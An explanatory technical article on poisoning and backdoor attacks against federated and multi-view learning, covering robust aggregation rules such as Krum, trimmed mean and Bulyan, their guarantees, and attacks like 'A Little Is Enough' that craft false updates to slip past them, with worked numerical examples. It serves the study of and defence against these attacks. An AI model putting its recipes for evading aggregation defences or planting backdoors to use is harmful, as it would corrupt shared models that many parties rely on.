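# Adversarial attacks on federated and multi-view learning

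## How shared training works and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into a better model and sends that out again. In multi-view learning, a broader and older idea, a model works from several descriptions of the same object, such as a photograph and its caption, or what a clinic and a fitness-tracker company each know about one patient. In both, the final model depends on contributions that nobody can fully check. An attacker who controls one contribution can make the model worse or give it a hidden behaviour.

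*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the term "federated learning" with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is too private to upload. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard and Apple used it in iOS 13, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The survey separates "cross-device" training, over as many as ten billion phones that will each probably take part only once, from "cross-silo" training among 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, most of which take part in every round. This difference matters for security because one dishonest hospital among five is a fifth of the participants, whereas one dishonest phone among millions may have no effect.

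### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a score of how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters lowers the loss a little, and ordinary training repeats this step many thousands of times.

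Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, spreads the steps over the clients. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ takes a number of gradient steps on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client returns that version and keeps its data.
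4. The server averages the versions, giving each a weight in proportion to the client's number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples among the clients in the round.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0.50, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples. After local training, they return 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. The server weights each value by the client's share of the examples, so the new value is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.51. Averaging the changes (+0.40, +0.10 and −0.10) with the same weights gives +0.01, which the server adds to the known starting value of 0.50 to get the same result. An "update" is whatever a client sends, either the change in its parameters or, if it computes only one step per round, the gradient.

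An attacker who controls the smallest client can move the average to 5.00 by returning 45.80. Each client also reports its own number of examples, so the attacker can raise the client's weight from 10% to 91% by claiming 9,100 examples instead of 100. Plain averaging limits neither the update nor the reported count, which is why much of the research concerns robust aggregation rules, replacements for the average that limit the effect of false updates.

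Letting clients take many steps alone reduces communication, which is the main constraint when the clients are phones. In one test by McMahan and colleagues, a small network for reading handwritten digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client sent one gradient per round, but only 20 when each client first made five passes over its data in small batches. Training alone for longer probably also weakens security, because the clients' honest updates can drift further apart, which makes a false one harder to spot.

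Those clients held random samples of the same collection of digits, but real clients' data differ in several ways, which Avent and colleagues list. People write the same letter with a different slant, kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and hardly anywhere else, parked cars have snow on them only in some places, and two people finish the same sentence with different words. Some clients also have far more data than others. This is called heterogeneity, or "non-IID" data (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues tried an extreme version by sorting the digits and dealing them out so that most clients held only two of the ten. Averaging still worked, but the network took 173 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, against 18 with shuffled data and the same training settings.

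Heterogeneity slows averaging but does not stop it from working. It is a bigger problem for detecting attacks, because an update far from all the others may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists heterogeneity among the factors that make attacks on training easier, for roughly this reason.

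### Parties that hold different features

The digit example is horizontal federated learning, in which every client has the same kind of information about different objects. In vertical federated learning, the parties have different information about the same people or objects, as when a bank and a shop in one town have many customers in common. If the data were one big table, horizontal federated learning would split it by rows and vertical federated learning by columns.

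*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to judge an applicant's risk. The insurer is the active party, which holds the labels (the correct answers used in training). A maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre are passive parties, which supply only features. Each passive party feeds its raw data through its own network, which turns the data into an embedding, a list of numbers that people can't interpret. The insurer joins the embeddings together, and its classifier uses them to predict the risk. The insurer never receives the raw health data, and the passive parties don't know what the model is for. Every party has to take part each time the insurer uses the model, so a dishonest passive party keeps its influence after training ends.

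In multi-view learning, the data that each of these parties holds is called a view. *polyview* (Debaussart-Joniec and Kalogeratos, 2026) defines a multi-view dataset as $M$ tables $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(M)}$ with $N$ rows each, where row $i$ describes the same object in every table. The tables can have very different widths. One of the paper's test sets describes 1,474 images in six views, which range from 40 to 1,984 features. When a different organisation holds each table, the result is the vertical arrangement, which *Active-Passive Federated Learning for Vertically Partitioned Multi-view Data* (2024) calls "vertically partitioned multi-view data". But many multi-view systems, such as a car with several cameras and a depth sensor, have a single owner.

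According to *A Survey on Multi-view Learning* (2013), methods for combining views mostly rely on one of two principles. The consensus principle holds that the views should agree, since they describe the same thing. The complementary principle holds that each view contains something the others lack. These principles conflict when it comes to security. A view that only repeats the others is easy to check but adds little. If a view is useful because it has information of its own, there is nothing to check that information against. Writing about settings with no attacker, Debaussart-Joniec and Kalogeratos warn that some views may be noisy or "even misleading".

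### The points of entry

The earliest place an attacker can interfere is a client's data. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or their labels, and the client then trains on them and follows the protocol as normal. This suits an attacker who can influence what a device collects but cannot control its software.

An attacker who does control the software can skip the training and write the update directly. This is model poisoning, and it is at least as powerful as data poisoning, because the attacker can send any update that poisoned data would produce. The attacker can also send values that no set of training images is likely to yield, such as the 45.80 in the example above. A defence against arbitrary updates should therefore also work against poisoned data, as Avent and colleagues point out.

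The server is the third place an attacker can interfere. It receives every update and decides which model each client gets, so whoever takes it over can attack the model at will. Even an honest server poses a privacy risk, because updates can reveal data. In many next-word models, for instance, the non-zero entries of a gradient show which words a user has typed. However, the server needs only the sum of the updates, and *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that gives it nothing else. In the simplest version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

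Suppose clients A, B and C want to add up 4, 3 and 6, keeping only the last two digits of every result (arithmetic modulo 100). A and B agree on the number 20, A and C on 35, and B and C on 50.

| Client | Private value | Calculation | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 + 20 + 35 | 59 |
| B | 3 | 3 − 20 + 50 | 33 |
| C | 6 | 6 − 35 − 50 = −79 | 21 |

The server adds 59, 33 and 21 to get 113, then keeps the last two digits to get the correct sum, 13. Each number on its own looks random. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out halfway.

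Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all users follow the protocol honestly, so they did not address false updates. The masks hide malicious updates as well as honest ones, which prevents the server from screening them individually. The masks also don't fully protect clients' updates from the server, which can get around them by sending clients different models.

In vertical federated learning, an attacker can also tamper with an embedding, both during training and when the model is in use. Zhao and colleagues note that this frees the attacker from limits on the raw data. An image has to consist of valid pixel values, but a party can send any numbers it chooses in an embedding.

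Finally, an attacker can leave training alone and alter the input to the finished model, perhaps in only one view, such as the image from one camera. An attack that began in training may also require altering the input, if the planted behaviour appears only when the input carries a particular mark.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Defences often look for disagreement, and disagreement in these systems has at least three sources that call for different treatment.

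Honest clients send different updates because their data differ, and those differences are useful information. If a server discards every unusual update, the resulting model will work for typical clients but fail for the others.

Participants may also hold different models. Federated averaging assumes that all clients in a round start from the same $w_t$, so any difference is a fault, but a client sees only its own copy and cannot tell whether the others received the same one. Clients could detect a difference by comparing copies, but Bonawitz and colleagues note that phones generally cannot contact one another directly and rely on the server to pass messages.

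A similar problem gave the field the word "Byzantine". In a 1982 allegory by the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, Byzantine generals must agree on a plan of attack by messenger while traitors among them tell different colleagues different things. In federated learning the word has a broader meaning, and a Byzantine client is one that may send anything.

Views of the same object can also contradict each other. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a room whose colour image and text description indicate a bathroom, while its depth image suggests a bedroom. Broken sensors, bad weather and communication errors can cause this without any attacker. The paper separates noisy views, which tend to produce unsure predictions, from misaligned ones, which often produce confident predictions that conflict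 with the rest. A system that gives more weight to confident views can cope with noise and still go wrong on a misaligned view, so an attacker would presumably try to create misaligned views.

### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. *XFED* (2026) describes the aim as causing incorrect predictions on a large portion of test inputs, whatever their class. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model then labels any green car with the mark as a bird and classifies other pictures as usual. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model labels all green cars as birds. The two goals are not always distinct, because an attack that ruins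 the model for everyone except a few clients closely resembles a targeted one.

Papers vary widely in what they assume the attacker knows, and their results are hard to compare without knowing those assumptions. XFED gives the attacker only the data and code on its own device and the global models it receives. *POLAR* (2025) adds the model's architecture and the training protocol, but no knowledge of the defence. At the other end of the range, the "global-knowledge" attacker in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) can read what the honest clients upload.

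The number of malicious clients matters as much, and is conventionally written as $f$ out of $n$. POLAR keeps the share below 10% and lets those clients coordinate, while *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks in which clients exchange updates with neighbours without a server, sets it at 15% by default. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, 15% is three hospitals, but among ten million phones it is 1.5 million, which is much harder for an attacker to control, and most of those phones would not take part in any given round.

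Two measures recur in the experiments. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which it gives the answer the attacker wants. If a model labels 9,200 of 10,000 ordinary pictures correctly and labels 475 of 500 marked green cars as birds, its main-task accuracy is 92% and the attack success rate is 95%. The fall in main-task accuracy measures the effect of an untargeted attack. A backdoor attacker wants both numbers high, because a drop in ordinary accuracy might reveal the attack. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adds the requirement that the backdoor survive after the malicious clients stop sending updates.

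An attack success rate also needs a baseline, which is how often a clean model gives the attacker's preferred answer. With only two possible answers, that might happen half the time by accident, and a reported 50% would then be no evidence that the attack worked.

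## One false gradient and the Krum rule

In the three-client example, the smallest client moved the average to 5.00 by returning 45.80. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no choice of weights prevents this. Their setting is a little simpler than federated averaging. In each round, each of the $n$ clients computes one gradient on a random sample of data, and the server combines the gradients into one and takes a single step. The paper assumes that the server is honest but that up to $f$ of the clients may be malicious. The malicious clients know everything the others send and can coordinate.

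Suppose the server combines the clients' vectors $V_1, \dots, V_n$ by any weighted sum in which no weight is zero:

$$F(V_1, \dots, V_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i$$

Plain averaging is the case where every $\lambda_i$ equals $1/n$. Let client $n$ be malicious, and let $U$ be any vector the attacker would like the server to use. The attacker sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

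The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other clients' terms. Those terms cancel, which leaves $U$ and completes the proof.

Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 5.2, and a sixth client wants the average to be −5. It sends 6 × (−5) − 5.2 = −35.2, and the server computes (5.2 − 35.2)/6 = −5. The attacker needs to know the sum of the honest values to hit its target exactly, but a guess can get close. If it guesses 5.0, it sends −35.0 and the average is −4.97. The server could undo the damage by setting the attacker's weight to zero, but only if it already knew which client to exclude.

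### Choosing the most central vector

The server could return the single vector closest to all the others instead of mixing them. For each vector, it would add up the squared distances to every other vector, then keep the one with the lowest total. A lone attacker gains little because a vector far from the honest ones has a very large total, but two attackers can defeat the rule completely.

To see why, write $\bar V$ for the average of all $n$ vectors. For any candidate $U$,

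$$\sum_{i} \|U - V_i\|^2 = n\,\|U - \bar V\|^2 + \sum_i \|V_i - \bar V\|^2$$

The last sum is the same for every candidate, so the rule selects the vector nearest to the average. By the lemma, one attacker can put the average anywhere. The first attacker moves it far from the honest vectors, and the second sends a vector exactly equal to it, which the rule then selects.

Suppose the five honest values are the same as before and the first attacker sends −100. The second sends the mean of the other six numbers, (5.2 − 100)/6 = −15.8. The average of all seven is then also −15.8, and the rule returns it. By adjusting the first number, the pair can make the rule return any value they choose.

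The squaring matters here because plain distances would give 1.0, an honest value, for these seven numbers. Blanchard and colleagues first introduce the idea with plain distances, but their argument needs squared ones. The plain-distance version is closely related to the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, whether or not any client sent it.

Another option is to average the $n - f$ vectors that lie closest together. This resists far-off vectors, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, worked out the computation required for 57 clients, 27 of them malicious. The server would have to check about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups, which would take more than five months per round at a billion groups per second.

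### How Krum works

Krum keeps the idea of a central vector but ignores the distant ones when it measures how central a vector is. (The name comes from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) The server has to decide in advance on $f$, the number of malicious clients it wants to tolerate. Then, in each round:

1. For each vector $V_i$, the server computes the squared distance to every other vector.
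2. It adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances, which gives the score of client $i$.
3. It uses the vector with the lowest score as the gradient for this round and discards the rest. If clients tie, the one with the smallest identifier wins.

The server must see each vector separately, so Krum can't run directly on the masked updates of secure aggregation.

Now suppose five honest clients send the same values as before and two malicious clients both send −20. Here $n = 7$ and $f = 2$, so each score uses the three nearest neighbours.

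| Vector | Three nearest others | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (two clients) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.09 |
| −20 (two clients) | −20, 0.9, 1.0 | 877.81 |

Krum returns 1.0. The two false vectors are at distance zero from each other, but Krum scores each vector by its distances to its three nearest neighbours, and for each false vector, two of those are honest vectors more than 20 away.

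In a footnote to *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) explain why Krum counts $n - f - 2$ neighbours. An honest client has at least $n - f - 1$ honest peers, so counting one neighbour fewer leaves at least one honest peer outside its neighbourhood. Any false vector inside is no farther away than that peer. The honest client's score therefore has an upper bound that depends only on the distances between honest vectors.

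A false vector can win only if its score is at least as low as every honest vector's. It has $n - f - 2$ neighbours, at most $f$ of them malicious, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$ to make this number at least one. A false vector can still win, but it must be close to some honest vector, which limits the harm it can do.

The condition allows almost half the clients in a large group to be malicious, for instance 48 out of 100. Small groups tolerate a smaller share, since one attacker requires at least five clients and two require at least seven. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) studies a group of only four and distinguishes between being able to compute Krum and meeting the condition for its guarantee. With four clients and $f = 1$, the server can compute Krum because each client has one neighbour to count, but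 the guarantee does not apply. The paper also tries two attackers among the four, as a stress test without theoretical support.

Krum's result depends on choosing $f$ well. If four of the seven clients sent −20, each would have three neighbours at distance zero, and Krum would return −20. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2017 paper asked how anyone could know the number of adversaries. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault describe $f$ as a contract between the system's designer and its operator, and leave the choice of its value as a separate problem.

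### What the guarantee covers

In the conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for this kind of training. What they proved is a property called $(\alpha, f)$-Byzantine resilience, which has two parts. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\mathbb{E}F$ the average output of the rule over the random choice of training examples. The first part is

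$$\langle \mathbb{E}F, g \rangle \ge (1 - \sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0$$

for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°. The left-hand side is the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. So the average step goes downhill, even if not by the steepest route. The second part is more technical and limits how often the rule can produce very large vectors, which could otherwise undo the progress of many ordinary steps.

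Krum has this property under two assumptions about the honest clients. Their gradients must be independent draws from the same distribution, with the true gradient as its mean. The noise in them must also be small compared with the gradient itself:

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n - f + \frac{f(n-f-2) + f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one. For 50 clients with 10 attackers, $\eta$ is about 19.6, so this distance must be less than about 5% of the true gradient's length. Averaging over $b$ training examples divides the distance by $\sqrt{b}$. If the typical distance for a single example equals the true gradient's length, each client must average at least 386 examples per round.

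Even then, the condition eventually fails, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, while the noise usually does not. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees only that the model reaches an almost flat region of the loss, where the gradient is no longer than the threshold in the formula. Inside that region, attackers can exploit the noise to steer Krum's choice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the region contains a good model, and many flat regions of a neural network's loss do not contain one.

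The assumption that federated learning breaks most obviously is a shared distribution. *SpectralKrum* (2025) makes this point about Krum, whose guarantees hold only when the honest updates form a tight cluster.

### Median, trimmed mean and MultiKrum

Two other rules treat each parameter separately and don't use distances. Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each parameter, a fraction $\beta$ at each end, and averages the rest. To remove every false value in the worst case, $\beta$ must be at least the share of malicious clients. With four clients and one value removed at each end, the two rules are identical, because both average the two middle values.

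MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores instead of keeping only one. On the seven values above, whose honest mean is 1.04, the rules give:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | (5.2 − 40)/7 | −4.97 |
| Krum | lowest score | 1.0 |
| Median | fourth of seven values in order | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, two removed at each end | (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/3 | 0.97 |
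| MultiKrum, $m = 3$ | (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 | 1.03 |

The trimmed mean is slightly low because it removes the two largest honest values along with the two false ones at the bottom. The attackers therefore keep a small influence, bounded by the spread of the honest values.

Yin and colleagues asked how small that influence can be. They point out that a server that always outputs zero is immune to attack and also useless, so robustness alone is a poor goal. Suppose each of $n$ clients has $N$ examples from the same distribution and a share $p$ of the clients is malicious. For strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the error of training with the trimmed mean is of the order

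$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The first term is the error the attackers add, and the second is the ordinary error from having limited data. No algorithm can improve on this order by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and ten attackers, both terms equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error that would exist anyway. The median has an extra term of order $1/N$, here 0.0001. These figures leave out constants and the dependence on the number of parameters, and the result applies to bowl-shaped losses, which are very different from those of neural networks.

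MultiKrum addresses a different weakness of Krum, which uses only one client's gradient and so loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging many honest ones. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault report that Krum can need up to $n$ times as many steps as averaging when nobody attacks. Blanchard and colleagues had already suggested selecting several vectors, and sketched a proof for a slow version that reruns Krum after removing each winner. They left open whether a faster version, which computes the scores once and takes the $m$ best vectors, is also resilient. *AGGREGATHOR*, published in 2019, gave a proof for every $m$ up to $n - f - 2$. In the same paper, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues built the rule into the machine-learning framework TensorFlow and measured a 19% overhead over standard TensorFlow when no attack took place.

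### A large error in one parameter

Krum scores a vector by its overall distance from others, and El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault showed in 2018 how an attacker can exploit this. Two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly on every parameter or enormously on one. Honest gradients differ slightly on every parameter. If the typical difference is $\delta$ and the model has $d$ parameters, the distance between two honest gradients is of the order $\delta\sqrt{d}$, which is large when $d$ is large. An attacker can copy the average honest gradient, change its value for a single parameter by an amount of that order, and stay about as close to the honest gradients as they are to each other.

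One of the networks they tested has about 80,000 parameters, and the other has a million. If honest clients typically differ by 0.01 on a parameter, the attacker's vector could be off by roughly 3 in the first network and 10 in the second and still look about as close as an honest one. The margin also grows with the number of attackers, because they all send the same vector and the zero distance between their copies lowers their scores.

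In the experiments, the attackers read the honest gradients each round, estimated the largest shift the rule would accept, and all submitted it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, there were 27 attackers and 30 honest clients. The attackers stopped after 50 rounds, but the model trained with Krum was still ineffective 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, there were 18 attackers and 21 honest clients. The attackers never stopped, and Krum's accuracy was 33% lower at round 1,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, made a big difference. With only 9 attackers among 39 clients, Krum failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, though it learned slowly.

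None of this contradicts the 2017 theorem, which never excluded flat regions with useless models. El Mhamdi and colleagues responded with Bulyan, a rule that adds a second stage to Krum or to a similar rule. (This name comes from a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire.)

1. The server runs Krum, moves the winning vector to a separate selection, and runs Krum again on what is left, until the selection contains $n - 2f$ vectors.
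2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f + 3$. The selection then contains at least $2f + 3$ vectors, so honest vectors form a majority even if all $f$ false ones are selected. Every value that survives the second stage lies between two honest values of the same parameter, so a vector with one extreme entry loses its influence on that parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this reduces the attacker's margin on each parameter from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the test with 9 attackers among 39 clients, Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging the honest gradients alone.

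Bulyan discards most of the data to do this. With those 39 clients, the server selects 21 vectors and then averages only three values per parameter. Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 43%, more than twice that of MultiKrum. Bulyan also works only if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, and it needs at least seven clients to tolerate a single attacker, which is more than some consortia have. Attackers can still spread small errors over many parameters, and *A Little Is Enough* (2019) used coordinated errors of this kind to get past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

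### A common measure of the worst case

The guarantees so far are hard to compare, since they rest on different definitions. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common one, which Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, turned into a single number for each rule, the robustness coefficient:

$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup \frac{\|F(V_1,\dots,V_n) - \bar V_S\|^2}{\operatorname{Var}_S}$$

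The set $S$ contains $n - f$ clients assumed to be honest, and $\bar V_S$ is the mean of their vectors. The numerator is the squared error of the rule. The denominator is the variance of the honest vectors, which is their average squared distance from $\bar V_S$. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all possible vectors and all choices of $S$. Unlike the 2017 definition, it involves no probabilities and does not assume that honest clients draw from the same distribution.

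In the seven-client example, the honest variance is 0.0104. The ratio is about 0.15 for Krum and about 3,500 for plain averaging. The attackers can make the ratio for plain averaging as large as they want by sending bigger numbers, so its coefficient is infinite.

No rule can have a coefficient of zero, because the server cannot be sure who is honest. Suppose that 40 of 50 clients send 0 and ten send 1, with $f = 10$. Perhaps the ten are malicious. Then the honest clients agree perfectly, and any rule with a finite coefficient has to return 0. But perhaps the ten are honest and ten of the zeros are false. The honest mean is then 10/40 = 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so by returning 0 the rule makes a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The same construction works for any $n$ and $f$, and gives a universal lower bound of

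$$\kappa^\star \ge \frac{f}{n - 2f}$$

For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove that the coefficient is at most $(1+\sqrt2)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$, slightly better than the earlier $6\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ of Allouah and colleagues. For even $n$ it is at least $\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}$. For MultiKrum with $m = n - f$, the upper bound is

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}} + \sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}} + \frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$$

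and the lower bound is $\frac{4f}{n-2f}$ when $n > 3f$. Bareilles and colleagues call this the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. It is the first for this coefficient, but the 2019 proofs had already established resilience in the older sense.

The table below shows the formulas' values for 50 clients and 10 attackers. The last column is the square root of the coefficient, which expresses the worst-case error as a distance.

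| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | Worst-case error, in honest standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any rule | 0.33 | none | at least 0.58 |
| Krum | 1.50 | 7.77 | between 1.22 and 2.79 |
| MultiKrum, $m = 40$ | 1.33 | 4.43 | between 1.15 and 2.11 |

The new upper bound for Krum is a modest improvement on the old bound of 8, but the lower bound is more informative. It shows that Krum's coefficient is at least 4.5 times the universal bound, so no better proof can bring it below that. The gap is much wider when attackers are rare. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, the universal bound is 0.001, while Krum's coefficient is still at least about 1, because Krum outputs one client's vector however many honest clients there are.

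Bareilles and colleagues note that practitioners usually prefer MultiKrum to Krum. The table partly supports this preference, since MultiKrum's upper bound is clearly lower. But the two ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum's worst case is better for these numbers. MultiKrum's upper bound also seems loose when there are few attackers. With $f = 0$ and $m = n$, MultiKrum is the plain average of honest vectors and makes no error, yet the formula gives an upper bound of 1. Tight values for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are still unknown.

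Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance between the honest clients' gradients, when each client computes its gradient on all its data. Allouah and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds of training, the squared length of the remaining gradient is at most $4\kappa^\star G^2$, where $\kappa^\star$ is the rule's coefficient. For the 50 clients, this limit is about 31 $G^2$ with Krum and 18 $G^2$ with MultiKrum, compared with 1.3 $G^2$ for a rule that reached the universal bound. If all honest clients had the same data, $G$ would be zero and the attackers would achieve nothing in the long run. The more the clients' data differ, the more attackers can achieve, even against a rule with a proven guarantee.

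Allouah and colleagues reduce this room by adding a step called nearest neighbour mixing before the aggregation rule. The server replaces each vector with the average of the $n - f$ vectors closest to it, including itself. In the seven-client example, this turns every honest value into 1.04, and Krum then returns the honest mean exactly. In general, the step reduces the coefficients of Krum and the median to the order of $f/n$, which is the best any rule can do up to a constant factor.

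## Small coordinated errors that robust rules accept

Robust rules limit an attacker's error to roughly the spread of the honest updates. The attacker can still do harm by repeating the same error in every round, because repeated errors add up, while honest errors point in different directions and mostly cancel out. *A Little Is Enough*, by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, uses this idea in an attack that needs neither access to honest clients' updates nor knowledge of the server's rule.

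### Estimating the honest spread

In each round, the malicious clients do the following:

1. Each one trains honestly on its own data but keeps the result.
2. They pool these results and compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$.
3. They all send the same false update, $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ for every parameter, where $z$ is a number they choose in advance.

If four malicious clients honestly compute 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter, the mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.11. With $z = 1$, all four send 1.16, which is lower than the honest value of 1.2 that one of them computed.

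The estimate is good if the attackers' data resemble the other clients' data. They did in the experiments, because every client held a random part of the same dataset. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, lists the assumptions as independent clients, identically distributed data and normally distributed updates.

### How large the shift can be

The attackers want $z$ to be as large as possible without the false value becoming an outlier. The paper's example has 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. The attackers need a majority of 26 to control the median of a parameter, so they are two short. They get those two if at least two honest values lie further out than the false one. If exactly two do, the values in order of size are 24 honest, 24 false and two honest, so both middle values are false.

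There are 26 honest clients, so the attackers look for the point with 24 of the 26 honest values below it. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution that lies less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean, and $s$ for the number of honest clients they need, the condition is

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}, \qquad s = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - f$$

Here this gives $\Phi(z) < 24/26 = 0.923$, so $z$ can be about 1.43.

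The February 2019 preprint has a different formula, $(n-s)/n$, which gives 48/50 = 0.96 and a shift of 1.75. This appears to be a mistake, because it counts the attackers among the clients whose values follow the normal distribution. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* wrote the condition with only honest clients in the count, and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the same version.

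Even the corrected value is optimistic, because it puts two honest values beyond the false one only on average. If the honest values are exactly normally distributed, the chance that at least two lie beyond the false one is about 60% for a given parameter. That chance is 28% at a shift of 1.75 and 93% at a shift of 1. When the server uses the median, having fewer than two weakens the attack only a little, because the median still lands among the highest honest values.

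### The image experiment

Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift does damage by shifting the updates of all 51 clients, with no defence in place. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 59.6% without a shift to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and 20.9% with a full one. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell less, from 96.1% to 82.4% at one standard deviation.

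They then made about 20% of the clients malicious, each sending updates one standard deviation off the mean, and compared four rules on CIFAR-10. The paper reports accuracy losses of 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. These must be relative losses, because a model with 59.6% accuracy can't lose 66 percentage points.

A rough calculation of how far each rule's output moves in one round explains the order. It assumes ten malicious clients and honest values that follow a normal distribution exactly. The trimmed mean in this experiment was a variant that keeps the 31 values nearest the median.

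| Rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Reported relative loss | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.20 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.50 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.83 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.00 | 66% | 20% |

Averaging dilutes ten false values among 51. The trimmed mean keeps all ten and discards 20 honest values, many of which lie on the other side of the mean and would have balanced the false ones. Bulyan's two stages discard even more honest values. Krum returns the false update itself, leaving 20%, almost the same as the 20.9% that resulted from shifting every client.

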